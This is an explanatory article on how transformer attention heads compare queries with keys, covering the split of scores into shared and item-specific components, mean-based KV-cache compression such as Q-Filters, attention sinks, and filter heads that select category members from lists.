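# Whether attention heads share query-key directions across inputs, and how to measure query-key geometry

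## How an attention head compares queries with keys

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Most of the computation handles each token separately, but attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. To select which tokens to copy from, a head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from every token it could attend to. It attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query.

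Interpretability researchers want to know what makes a query match a key. Suppose we give a model a list of objects and ask for the fruit, and a head attends to "apple". When we ask for the animal instead, the same head attends to "dog". The head might use nearly the same query direction in both cases, a separate direction for each category, or a shared direction plus one that changes with the category. This matters in practice because a researcher who finds a shared direction on fruit prompts has also found it for animals, but one who finds a fruit-specific direction has to start again with the next category.

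### From the residual stream to attention weights

The usual notation comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an Anthropic study of very small transformers with little besides attention layers. In this notation, a token's residual stream is its starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. The stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, while a single head often works in a space of 64 or 128 dimensions.

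Write x for the stream at the token that reads, y for the stream at an earlier token, and d for the width of the head. The head has two learned matrices, W_Q and W_K, and computes

q = W_Q x, k = W_K y

score = q·k / √d

The dot product q·k multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It is large when long vectors point the same way, zero when they stand at right angles, and negative when they point apart. The softmax function then turns one query's scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ into attention weights:

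weight on token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights are positive and add up to one, so a head cannot lower all of them together, even when nothing in the context is relevant (*Affine-Scaled Attention*, 2026). In practice, much of the attention goes to a sink token, usually the first token of the text.

What a head copies, once the weights are set, depends on other matrices, and Elhage and colleagues showed that one can study the two halves separately. For the half that picks the tokens, substitute the definitions of q and k into the score:

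score = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y / √d

The half of an attention head that compares queries with keys is called the QK circuit, and the product W_Qᵀ W_K is the query-key matrix. Running a model with this product multiplied out would be very slow, but the formula shows that W_Q and W_K affect the scores only through their product. Changing the coordinates of all the queries, with a matching change to the keys, therefore leaves every score the same.

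### Directions, features and the tools for finding them

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. The query-key matrix is as wide as the residual stream on both sides, yet its rank cannot exceed the width of the head, as Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, point out. A head therefore ignores most of what the stream contains. Singular value decomposition breaks such a matrix into matched pairs of directions, ordered by strength:

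q·k = σ₁ (x·u₁)(y·v₁) + σ₂ (x·u₂)(y·v₂) + …

with at most d terms. Each u is a direction on the query side and its partner v a direction on the key side. These are the singular vectors. The number σ sets how much the pair adds to the score when both directions are present. All the u's stand at right angles to one another, and so do all the v's.

A feature is a property of the input, such as a word naming an animal, that the model represents as a direction or a small subspace. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, also require a feature to have some function in the model. When a model has more features than dimensions, the features have to share space and interfere with one another, which is called superposition. Franco and colleagues trained a toy network in which 20 features in a 10-dimensional space settled into ten pairs,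 with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. A real head has 64 or 128 dimensions, fewer than the residual stream it reads from, so it has less room for features.

Researchers often pull features out of superposition by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal vector as the sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction is a candidate feature. The training takes a lot of compute, and Franco and colleagues also object that the method uses the model's activations but ignores its weights.

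After finding a direction, researchers still need to test whether the model uses it. One test is activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces an internal vector in one run with the vector from another run and looks at what changes. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, applied this test to a head that helps predict methionine, the amino acid with which proteins normally start. The head's query depended on both content from earlier layers and the correct rotation for its position.

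That rotation comes from rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Su and colleagues proposed and most current language models use. RoPE splits a query or key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, some pairs quickly and others slowly. The dot product then depends on the two positions only through their offset δ, the key's position minus the query's. It equals q·R(δ)k, where R(δ) is the rotation for that offset; *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) gives a short derivation. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that for any query and any distance there is a key whose weight is largest at exactly that distance, so RoPE need not favour nearby tokens.

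### What it means to share a direction

We can record one head's query on each of several inputs from different classes, such as prompts about fruit and prompts about animals. The obvious way to compare two queries is the cosine between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

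*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that attention depends only on the differences between scores. Before scaling, a query q favours key a over key b by q·(a − b), so only the component of q along a − b affects which key scores higher, however large the rest of q is. Overall similarity between queries is therefore an imperfect guide to which keys they favour.

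When a head gives some keys more weight than others, does the part of the query responsible lie along the same direction for every class of input, along a different direction for each class, or along a mix of shared and class-specific directions? The same question applies to keys, with the roles of query and key swapped.

### Splitting the score into shared and item-specific parts

One way to get at this is to divide every query into a shared component, which is the same for all inputs, and an item-specific component, which is whatever remains. The usual estimate of the shared component is the mean. Write q̄ for the mean query and q′ for the remainder q − q̄, and likewise k̄ and k′ for keys. Multiplying out gives four terms:

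q·k = q̄·k̄ + q′·k̄ + q̄·k′ + q′·k′

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024) used this identity in *SageAttention* to make attention run faster. They computed scores with 8-bit integers, which have only 127 steps on either side of zero. In the models they examined, a key was typically a large vector common to all tokens plus a small signal particular to each, and the common part used up most of those steps. They therefore subtracted the mean key before rounding. On the video generator CogVideoX, one quality measure was 3.768 at full precision, 1.924 when they rounded queries and keys token by token, and 3.734 when they subtracted the mean first.

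They could throw the mean key away because, without position encoding in the way, it has no effect on attention at all. The two terms that contain k̄ add up to q·k̄. That amount depends on the query but is the same for every key. Call it c, after scaling, and put it into the softmax:

exp(s_j + c) / Σ exp(s_i + c) = exp(c) exp(s_j) / (exp(c) Σ exp(s_i)) = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_i)

The c drops out. Any vector that all the keys share cancels in the same way, so k̄ need not be the true mean. Some models add the same learned bias vector to every key, and both *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) and *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) conclude that this bias is redundant.

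The mean query is another matter. The term q̄·k′ differs from key to key but stays put when the query changes, so it ranks the keys in the same way for every input. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SageAttention2*, moved to 4-bit numbers and subtracted a mean from the queries too, and they had to compute this term separately and add it back to get the right answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SageBwd*, set out the same four terms for a version of the method that works during training. What survives the softmax is

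weight on a key ∝ exp(q̄·k′ / √d) × exp(q′·k′ / √d)

that is, a fixed preference among the keys, multiplied by a correction that depends on the query.

There is good evidence that trained models have such fixed preferences. Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, found that in the deeper layers of vision transformers, whose tokens are image patches, a few patches received most of the attention whatever the query was. They then gave each head a learned number for each token and added it to all the scores for that token. Training set no explicit target for this number, but it came to approximate the token's average score over all queries, more closely in deeper layers. That average is q̄·k, up to scaling, so the averages rank the keys as the mean query does.

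*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about an aunt called Mary Sue. Part of the score in the relevant heads came from a constant term on the query side interacting with name-related features on the key side, which suggests that these heads favour names in general, regardless of the details about this aunt. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) gives an extreme example, a hand-built head whose score is one coordinate of the key, whatever the query.

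How much of a query counts as shared depends on the set one averages over, though the sum of the terms stays the same. *SageAttention2* averages over a block of tokens from one sequence, so its mean can contain whatever those tokens have in common, including their subject matter. A mean over thousands of unrelated prompts would leave most of that in the item-specific part.

With RoPE, the mean key no longer cancels. RoPE rotates it by an angle that depends on the key's position, so its contribution to the score, q·R(δ)k̄, varies from one key to the next. (A constant vector subtracted after the rotation still cancels exactly.) The mean query and mean key together contribute the term q̄·R(δ)k̄, which raises the scores of keys at certain distances. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, isolated this effect by training a single head to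 copy the token a fixed number of places back. The means accounted for between 68% and 86% of the average squared length of the head's queries and keys, compared with under 2% for vectors with no common direction. When the target was two or three places back, the curve they computed from the means alone peaked at exactly that distance.

*TriAttention* (2026) reports that, in three language models, a curve computed only from a head's mean query and mean key correlated with the head's actual scores at above 0.5, averaged over heads. That is fairly strong for a formula that uses no information about the specific text, but the item-specific terms still account for much of the variation in scores.

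### Fruit, animals and a comma

An imaginary head with only two dimensions shows how the terms divide the work. Let the first axis separate nouns from punctuation, and the second separate fruit from animals. The query is (3, 1) when the prompt asks for a fruit and (3, −1) when it asks for an animal. The keys are (1, 1) for "apple", (1, −1) for "dog" and (−1, 0) for a comma. There is no position encoding. The mean query is then (3, 0) and the mean key (1/3, 0), and the scores, leaving out the division by √d, break down like this:

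| Query and key | q̄·k̄ | q′·k̄ | q̄·k′ | q′·k′ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fruit, apple | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| fruit, dog | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| fruit, comma | 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −3 |
| animal, apple | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| animal, dog | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| animal, comma | 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −3 |

The two columns that contain k̄ are constant across keys, so they don't affect the softmax. In the q̄·k′ column, both nouns score six points higher than the comma for either query, so only the q′·k′ column distinguishes apple from dog.

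The two queries are similar as whole vectors. Each has a squared length of 10 and their dot product is 8, so their cosine is 0.8. They are identical on the first axis, which accounts for 90% of each query's squared length. But the apple key and the dog key differ by (0, 2), which lies entirely on the second axis, so only the remaining 10% affects which key scores higher.

Removing one component of the query at a time shows what each contributes. With the full fruit query, the softmax puts 88% of the weight on apple, 12% on dog and about 0.1% on the comma. With only the shared part of the query, (3, 0), apple and dog get 50% each. With only the item-specific part, (0, 1), apple still gets about 7.4 times as much weight as dog, but the comma's share rises to 24%.

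A researcher who compared whole queries in this head would correctly report one shared direction. Another researcher, who patched the second coordinate and saw attention move from apple to dog, would also be correct to report that fruit and animals have different directions. In the copying head that Singh and colleagues trained, by contrast, the shared component determines which position the head attends to.

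There are four current accounts of how real heads compare queries with keys. They are based on measurements of different parts of the score, so more than one can be true of the same head. The simplest is that a single direction, common to all inputs, accounts for most of the head's selection. The second is that each category has its own direction, as Lee and colleagues found for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries in heads that pick items from a list. Franco and colleagues examine the head's weights and argue that a few pairs of singular vectors align with the features that the head matches. Kamath and colleagues decompose both the query and the key into sparse-autoencoder features and describe the score as the sum of many interactions, each between one query feature and one key feature.

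## The case for one direction shared by all inputs

The idea that a head relies on one direction for every input grew out of research on anisotropy, the tendency of vectors inside a transformer to point in similar directions. Because of this tendency, the vectors of two random tokens from unrelated texts often have a clearly positive cosine. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) examined whether queries and keys also become anisotropic, and when this starts.

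### Drift during training

One study used MultiBERT, a family of BERT language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. It ran 128 samples of Wikipedia text through each checkpoint and averaged the queries and the keys separately for each head. Both means moved away from the origin as training went on, and in almost all heads they moved along nearly the same line. They tended to move in the same direction along that line in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last layers, making the cosine between them negative there. Chance is a poor explanation for this alignment because the heads have 64 dimensions, where two unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular.

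Godey and colleagues plotted the drift on axes computed from queries and keys together, which could exaggerate differences between the two. They therefore repeated the plots with axes computed from the queries alone and from the keys alone, and saw the same drift. Other random seeds gave similar results.

Some drift is expected, because if the residual stream has a large mean, the queries and keys will usually have one too. A head's mean query is W_Q x̄ and its mean key is W_K x̄, where x̄ is the mean of the residual stream (each also includes a constant if the model adds one). But two unrelated matrices would send x̄ in unrelated directions, so training produced the parallel drift.

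As the means drifted, scores grew in magnitude and attention concentrated on fewer tokens. This also happened in an untrained layer when Godey and colleagues added the same vector to all its inputs. They present the link as a correlation and do not prove that sharp attention requires the drift.

### Q-Filters: ranking keys by one projection

A practical problem led to a test of this observation. When a language model generates text, it stores the keys of all earlier tokens, along with the vectors that its heads copy, in the KV cache. The cache grows with the text, so engineers want to delete the entries that later queries will ignore, but they have to choose them before those queries exist. If one direction accounts for much of how a head scores keys on every input, they should still be able to choose well.

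Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Filters*, do this with a single direction per head:

1. Run sample texts through the model and stack the head's queries as the rows of a matrix.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of that matrix, without subtracting the mean. This gives directions v₁, v₂, … at right angles to one another, ordered by how much of the queries' squared length lies along each.
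3. Choose the sign of v₁ so that the queries project positively on it overall, and call the result u.
4. During generation, compute k·u for every stored key and delete the keys with the lowest values.

In the Llama models they examined, the queries had a clearly non-zero mean along v₁ and a mean close to zero along all the other directions. Write E for the average over queries. Splitting the dot product along these directions gives

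E[q·k] = E[q·u] (k·u) + E[q·v₂] (k·v₂) + E[q·v₃] (k·v₃) + …

Every term after the first is close to zero, which leaves

E[q·k] ≈ κ (k·u), with κ = E[q·u] > 0

A key's average score is therefore proportional to its projection on u.

Part of this is algebra, since the average of q·k is always q̄·k. The empirical findings are that the mean query lies along the strongest singular direction, which happens when the mean is large compared with the spread around it, and that u hardly changes from one text to another. Godey and colleagues computed u from datasets in different domains and languages, and from models before and after post-training, and the resulting directions had a high average cosine similarity to each other. About 1,000 queries per head were nearly enough to find u. *TriAttention* ranks keys by their dot product with the mean query after allowing for distance, and mean queries computed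 from the HTML of Google's homepage worked about as well as ones from chat conversations (46.2% against 46.7% accuracy).

In the great majority of heads, the keys project negatively on u, so the favoured keys are those with the least negative projections. This explains the older finding that short keys attract more attention than long ones, because lengthening a key that points away from the queries makes its score more negative. But length ignores the angle between key and query, and in most heads of Llama-3.2-1B the projection on u tracked attention better than length did.

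The usual test is to hide one sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text (the haystack) and ask about it. Q-Filters achieved 99% accuracy after shrinking the cache 32-fold. At 64-fold compression, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 91% over texts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. In these tests the researchers left the first two layers uncompressed. The method had a smaller advantage on Qwen-2.5, which adds constant vectors to its queries and keys. Early experiments on OLMo 2, which normalises its queries and keys, failed.

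Park, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *KeyDiff*, rank keys without any queries at all. They noticed in Llama-3.2-3B that keys unlike the other keys received high attention whichever token was reading, so they delete the keys most similar to the mean key. Suppose that a query has cosine α with the mean key and β with some key k*, where α is negative and β positive. Their theorem can be rearranged as

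cos(k̄, k*) ≤ 1 − (β − α)²/2

With α = −0.6 and β = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.28, so a key that attracts queries must be quite different from the average key. When the cache had room for about 8,000 tokens, KeyDiff lost at most 0.04% of accuracy on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks. This removed only about 23% of the cache, so it is a much milder test than the needle experiments.

### Opposed clusters and the sink token

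*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of queries and keys in Llama 3, Gemma and OLMo models on Wikipedia text. Before the rotation that encodes position, two queries from the same head usually had a cosine close to 1, and so did two keys. The cosine between a query and a key was slightly negative on average. In Llama 3, the first singular direction of a head's queries or keys held over 75% of their variance about the origin on average, with individual heads ranging from about half to nearly all. A head's queries and keys therefore typically form two tight clusters on different sides of the origin, though not exactly opposite each other.

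Negative scores are not a problem, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. They also make it easy for a head to have a default token to attend to. The first token's key has an unusually small norm, so its dot product with any query is close to zero, which is higher than the negative scores of ordinary keys. The first token therefore becomes this default, called the sink token. A key that matches the query only needs a score near zero to compete with it.

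As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 ordinary keys each have a score of −8 and the sink has a score of 0. The sink then gets 75% of the attention, and each ordinary key gets about 0.025%. If one ordinary key matches the query and its score rises to 0, it and the sink get 43% each. The matching key's attention has increased by a factor of about 1,700, even though its score of 0 would look like no match if considered alone.

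On this account, the shared part of the query separates the sink key from ordinary keys, because ordinary keys have the mean key in common and the sink key mostly lacks it. This sets how well an ordinary key must match the query before the head attends to it instead of the sink. The item-specific parts determine which ordinary key stands out from the others.

Wertheimer and colleagues also use the clusters to explain why models with rotary position encoding fail on texts longer than those they trained on. Past Llama 3's training length of 8,000 tokens, the rotated clusters spread out and overlap, and the sink's share of attention falls towards zero. The researchers then trained one-billion-parameter models on texts of 4,000 tokens. With ordinary rotation, the score on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, fell from 39.7 to 0.01 when the texts doubled in length. Leaving half the coordinates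 unrotated, which keeps the clusters partly separate, did not prevent the collapse. When they also removed the slow rotations from the other half, the score fell only from 39.2 to 29.7. This fits their account, but it also fits the older explanation that models fail at rotation angles absent from their training, because the remaining, faster rotations had covered every angle during training.

A sink key probably draws attention partly because it is aligned with the queries, not only because it is short. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key is short but has a large positive cosine with the queries, and *SinkRouter* (2026) concludes that alignment is the more likely cause of the sink. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that attention to the sink dropped sharply when the dominant coordinate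 of the sink key was set to zero. This change made the key even shorter, so if shortness were enough, attention to the sink should have changed little.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports the most direct test, which used models that read both images and text. The test replaced the keys of eight random image tokens with the key of the text's sink token. Those eight tokens then received between 91% and 97% of the attention within the image, while a random key of the same length drew at most 9%. The experiment covered one layer in each of four models, on 20 images, but it is strong evidence that in those layers a specific key direction attracts queries in general.

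Heads differ in how much they depend on such a direction. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the queries in some heads align with the nearly constant sink key, so those heads attend to the sink by default. In other heads, the queries align better with the ordinary keys, and attention depends on the meaning of the tokens.

### What a large first component leaves out

The figure of 75% needs care, because variance about the origin includes the mean itself. For any set of queries,

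average of |q|² = |q̄|² + average of |q′|²

where q′ is the item-specific component. The left-hand side is the total variance about the origin. When one direction accounts for most of it, the usual reason is that the mean is long. It does not follow that the queries differ from one another mainly along that direction. The two queries of the imaginary fruit-and-animal head, for instance, differed only at right angles to it.

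The percentages refer to squared lengths, so the remainder is also larger than it may seem. If 75% of a query's squared length lies along one direction, the remainder is half as long as the query. *TriAttention* measures concentration by dividing the length of the mean vector by the average length of the vectors, which gives 1 when they all point the same way. In Qwen3-8B the result was between 0.977 and 0.980 on mathematics, code and chat, and about 90% of heads were above 0.95. These results are very strong evidence for a stable shared component. But if the vectors have equal length, a value of 0.98 means each still has an item-specific component about a fifth as long as the vector. That can easily be enough to decide between two keys, because a key whose score is 3 higher gets about 20 times the weight.

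Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, followed the spread around the mean during training. They trained 36 small models, with 4 to 8 million parameters, to predict text one character at a time. Their measure was the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λ's are the variances along the principal directions. If the variance is spread evenly over m directions, PR equals m. These variances are taken about the mean, so a shared component adds nothing to them however long it is.

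Averaging over random seeds left 54 layers to compare. The ratio for queries rose in 49 of them, the ratio for keys fell in 50, and the gap between the two grew in all 54. So the queries in these models came to vary in more directions around their mean, while Godey and colleagues found that the mean itself grew in MultiBERT. The two trends are compatible, but one would not expect queries to vary in more directions if a single direction were replacing all the others.

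Narrowing the keys seems to affect how sharply a model attends. When Gupta and colleagues repeatedly shrank the weaker directions of the key weights during training, attention entropy, which is higher when attention is more spread out, ended at 2.08 instead of 2.19. Restoring the directions' initial strengths raised it to 2.29. Freezing the query weights raised it further, to 2.55, so the keys are not the only influence.

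The trend probably does not last through a full training run. Gupta and colleagues also examined public checkpoints from six larger models, and the gap between queries and keys grew over training in only one of them. In GPT-2 small, the gap rose steeply in the first few per cent of training and then shrank, which suggests that the trend in the small models belongs to an early phase of training. The participation ratios also describe whole layers with all their heads joined, so they cannot be used to tell how many directions any one head uses.

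### Average attention and particular choices

The success of Q-Filters shows that one direction predicts how much attention a key receives on average, but that direction doesn't necessarily determine which key a given query selects. In the imaginary head, the mean query was (3, 0), so u is (1, 0) and κ is 3. The average scores are 3 for apple, 3 for dog and −3 for the comma, as the formula predicts. Q-Filters would correctly delete the comma first, but it would have no basis for choosing between apple and dog if it had to delete a second key, even though every query in the example gives one of them a clearly higher score.

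Q-Filters uses the projection on u only to decide which keys to delete. The model then compares the full query with every remaining key. In a text of 64,000 tokens, 64-fold compression still leaves about 1,000 keys per head. The needle results therefore show that the keys needed for retrieval usually rank near the top along u, but the model may still use the rest of the query to distinguish them from the other remaining keys.

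Results on harder retrieval tasks are consistent with this. On RULER, with the cache of Llama-3.1-70B compressed eight-fold, Q-Filters scored 71.1 when the model had to find a single planted item, but only 22.9 when it had to find one item among several similar ones. Part of the drop may reflect the harder task. The other compression methods scored 15.1 or below on the second task, and Godey and colleagues give no score for the uncompressed model alongside these results.

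*TriAttention* gives a fuller comparison on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Qwen3-8B solved 57.1% of them with its full cache. With a cache of 2,048 tokens chosen by TriAttention's ranking, it solved 42.1%, but only 18.8% when the ranking left out the part that uses the mean query. The mean query is clearly useful for deciding what to keep, but it does not identify everything needed for later queries.

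In *RefineKV*, Lian, Zhai and Liu (2026) measured how much those needs vary. For each query, they selected the keys with the highest weights until these covered 90% of its attention, which took 17.6% of the cache on average. The selections for all queries combined covered 96.4% of the cache. Queries always attend to the tokens just before them, which could inflate the combined figure as the text moves along, but the gap between the two figures remained large without each query's 64 most recent tokens. Almost every key is important to some query, so a fixed ranking for all queries will put some keys near the bottom that a particular query needs.

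## The case for a separate direction for each category

If different queries need different keys, some part of the query must change from one request to the next. Lists make that part easier to study because an experimenter can change the category while keeping the task the same. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, did this mainly with Llama-70B, an 80-layer model from Meta. A typical prompt contains a list (a bus, a peach, a phone and a pen) and a request for the fruit, and ends with "Answer:". At the final colon, certain heads in the middle layers attend to the peach. If the request is for the vehicle, the same heads attend to the bus.

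The researchers call these filter heads, after the filter function in programming, which takes a list and a test, called the predicate, and returns the items that pass. Here the predicate is "is this a fruit?". In these prompts the question comes after the list, and the model reads from left to right, so the keys of the listed items are already fixed when it reaches the question. The information about which category to pick must therefore be in the filter head's query. It is less obvious that the same query would work on another list.

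### Moving a query into another prompt

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this with activation patching:

1. Run the model on a source prompt that asks for, say, a fruit, and save the head's query at the last token.
2. Run it on a destination prompt that has a different list and asks for a vehicle. This list also contains a fruit, which the model should ignore.
3. Run the destination prompt again with the saved query in place of the head's own, and leave everything else alone.

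In the third run, the attention of head 19 in layer 35 shifted from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list. The researchers saved the query before applying the rotation that encodes position, so it did not include the rotation for its old position.

Patching a whole query may sound like a crude test, but the shared component drops out of it. Before scaling, the swap changes a key's score by

(q_source − q_destination)·k = (q′_source − q′_destination)·k

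because the mean query is in both. The experiment therefore tests the item-specific component and puts no limit on how long the shared component is. A head could have nearly parallel queries, as *TriAttention* found in most heads of Qwen3-8B, and still pass.

Patching one head was usually too weak to change the model's answer. Head 19 of layer 35 had the largest effect, raising the fruit's logit (the model's raw score for a word, before it converts scores into probabilities) by about 3.5. The next head managed about 1.4. The remaining filter heads go on selecting the vehicle, and other parts of the network can compensate for the change. The researchers therefore looked for a set of heads that work together. They gave every head in the model a switch m and set its query to

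q = m q_source + (1 − m) q_destination

They then trained the switches on 1,024 examples to raise the logit of the target item and lower the average logit of the other items, while penalizing the number of heads switched on. With the penalty they chose, 79 heads remained, fewer than 2% of the total. The training objective did not include attention patterns, but the remaining heads, taken together, attended to the matching items.

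The main measure is a causality score, the share of examples in which patching all the chosen heads makes the model rank the target item above every other item in the list. Each score comes from 512 examples that the model answers correctly without patching.

Some early failures showed that the queries carry more than the predicate. The model sometimes chose the item at the same position in the list as the source prompt's answer, perhaps because filter heads in later layers used the output of earlier ones. Averaging the query over versions of the source prompt with the answer in different positions raised the scores by 7 to 10 percentage points. The researchers also patched the last two tokens instead of one, in case the model had started filtering at the word "Answer". This mattered less, since patching the last token alone still scored 0.819 on objects.

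### Which predicates the heads handle

The researchers chose the heads using only questions about types of object, then tested the same heads on other kinds of question. They repeated the work on Google's Gemma-27B, using heads found in that model. The reminder in the table is a line before the list, such as an instruction to recall the listed people's nationalities.

| Question asks for | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B |
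|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| Profession | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| Nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 |
| Nationality, with reminder | 0.625 | 0.404 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.410 |
| Country of a landmark, with reminder | 0.670 | 0.455 |
| Word that rhymes | 0.041 | 0.018 |

With 512 examples, the difference between objects and professions in Llama-70B could easily be chance. The lower scores for nationalities and landmarks probably involve the keys. A query for "Chinese" can match an actor's key only if the model has already recalled where the actor comes from, and the reminder helped by prompting it to do so. Rhymes are a real exception. Since the score counts only questions that the model answers correctly, Llama-70B must find rhymes mostly through some other mechanism.

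An equal number of random heads scored 0.00, as did induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Filter heads also exist in smaller models, where the scores for objects were 0.856 in Gemma-9B and 0.826 in Llama-8B.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

A query saved from a fruit prompt might contain the answer, such as "plum", rather than the predicate. That query would still match an apple better than a watch in the next list, because apples are more like plums. To check this, Sen Sharma and colleagues used source prompts that asked for a category with no member in the list. The causality score was still 0.80, so the patch does not depend on a stored answer.

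They tested the keys by adding a second swap. After patching in the fruit query, they exchanged the fruit's key with the key of an item that fitted neither question. If the keys carry the category, attention should go to the unrelated item, which now has the fruit's key. The model gave that item as its answer in 78.3% of examples. The test used only single-token items, but it is good evidence that the match takes place between the query and the key.

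The heads are also necessary for the task. When the researchers restricted the 79 heads so that the last token could read only from the start of the text, accuracy at picking one item fell from 100% to 22.5%. Doing the same to random heads left it at 99.6%. This kind of ablation is weaker evidence about content than patching, because a head can be necessary for an answer even if its query doesn't mean the same thing elsewhere. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) draws the same distinction between a component that is necessary for a behaviour and one whose activation transfers.

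### How far a predicate travels

The saved queries worked well across languages. Gemma-27B scored between 0.760 and 0.852 for every combination of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, so a query from a Thai question works about as well on an English list as one from an English question. Switching the list between a single line and bullet points made almost no difference. In Llama-70B, the score stayed close to 0.8 with seven other items in the list.

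Transfer across tasks was less reliable. The six tasks tested all involve finding the matching items and then doing something with them: naming the only match, giving its letter in a multiple-choice question, naming the first match, naming the last, counting the matches, and saying whether there is one. Heads found on one of the first four tasks mostly worked on the other three. But queries from the tasks that ask for the first or last match transferred poorly to other tasks, even though the heads worked well within each task. A query for "the first building" seems to mix the category with the instruction, so the model may not use a single "building" query in every task.

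Counting and checking for a match depend much less on these heads. Ablating the heads found for counting reduced accuracy only to 89.8%, and ablating those found for checking reduced it to 98.6%. Llama-70B must therefore have other mechanisms for identifying fruits.

### When the question comes before the list

The order of the prompt mattered even more. Llama-70B answers 99.32% of the object questions correctly whether the question comes before or after the list. But when the question comes first in both the source and destination prompts, the causality score is close to zero (0.055 in Gemma-27B).

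Sen Sharma and colleagues' proposed explanation is that when the question comes before the items, a model can check each item as it processes it and flag the one that matches, so that at the end it only has to find the flag. Programmers call this eager evaluation, as opposed to lazy evaluation, which delays the check until the result is needed.

They first removed the flag by replacing each list item's residual-stream vectors with those of the same word in a neutral text that asked no question. Accuracy fell to 46.09% when the question came first, but only to 96.06% when it came last. So the items carry information that depends on the question, and the model uses it, although 46% is still higher than guessing would give.

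The second test moved the flag to another item. Sen Sharma and colleagues illustrate it with a list of a watch, a peach, a truck, a monkey and a knife, and a question that asks for the fruit. They replace the monkey's vectors with those from a prompt that asked for an animal, and every other item's vectors with those from prompts that asked for a category the item doesn't belong to. Only the monkey should then have a flag. In tests of this kind, the model consistently chose the flagged item, except when the researchers also overwrote the final tokens late in the network, which copied in the answer from another prompt. Moving the flag had almost no effect when the question came after the list.

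The flag that a question about animals put on the monkey also works for a question about fruit, so the flag seems to be much the same for every category. A head could detect it with one query, whatever the question, and all inputs would then share one direction. This common query is a reasonable guess, but the experiments by Sen Sharma and colleagues do not confirm it. They add and remove the flag by replacing an item's entire residual-stream vectors in every layer, and they never locate it in query-key space or identify the heads that read it.

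The two methods can also coexist. In Gemma-27B, a query saved from a question-last prompt scored 0.412 when moved into a question-first prompt. The keys in the question-first prompt evidently still contain enough information about the category for a filter head to use.

### How many directions carry the category

Whole-query patching cannot determine how many directions the predicates occupy or the angles between them. A head that handles sixteen categories could give each one its own direction at right angles to the rest, but it could also fit them all into two dimensions. In the second case, the categories could be spaced evenly around a circle, 22.5° apart, with each category's query and keys pointing the same way. A query would then score highest with keys of its own category. The cosine between neighbouring categories is 0.92, so if a perfect match has a scaled score of 40, a neighbour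 scores 37, and the match gets about 20 times the neighbour's attention weight. A patched query would redirect attention in this head just as it would in a head with sixteen perpendicular directions.

A classifier that the researchers built from a filter head gives us a lower limit. They saved one query q_c for each class c, took the internal vector h of a word, and chose the class with the largest value of

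q_c · W_K h

This requires no training, and with head 19 of layer 35 it performed well on 238 objects in 16 classes. Now suppose that the queries differed only along one direction w, so that q_c = q̄ + a_c w. With k = W_K h, the value for class c would be

q̄·k + a_c (w·k)

The first term is the same for every class, so the winner would always be the class with the largest or smallest a_c, depending on the sign of w·k. The other fourteen classes could never win. The class-specific parts of the queries must therefore span at least two dimensions, and the circle shows that two could be enough.

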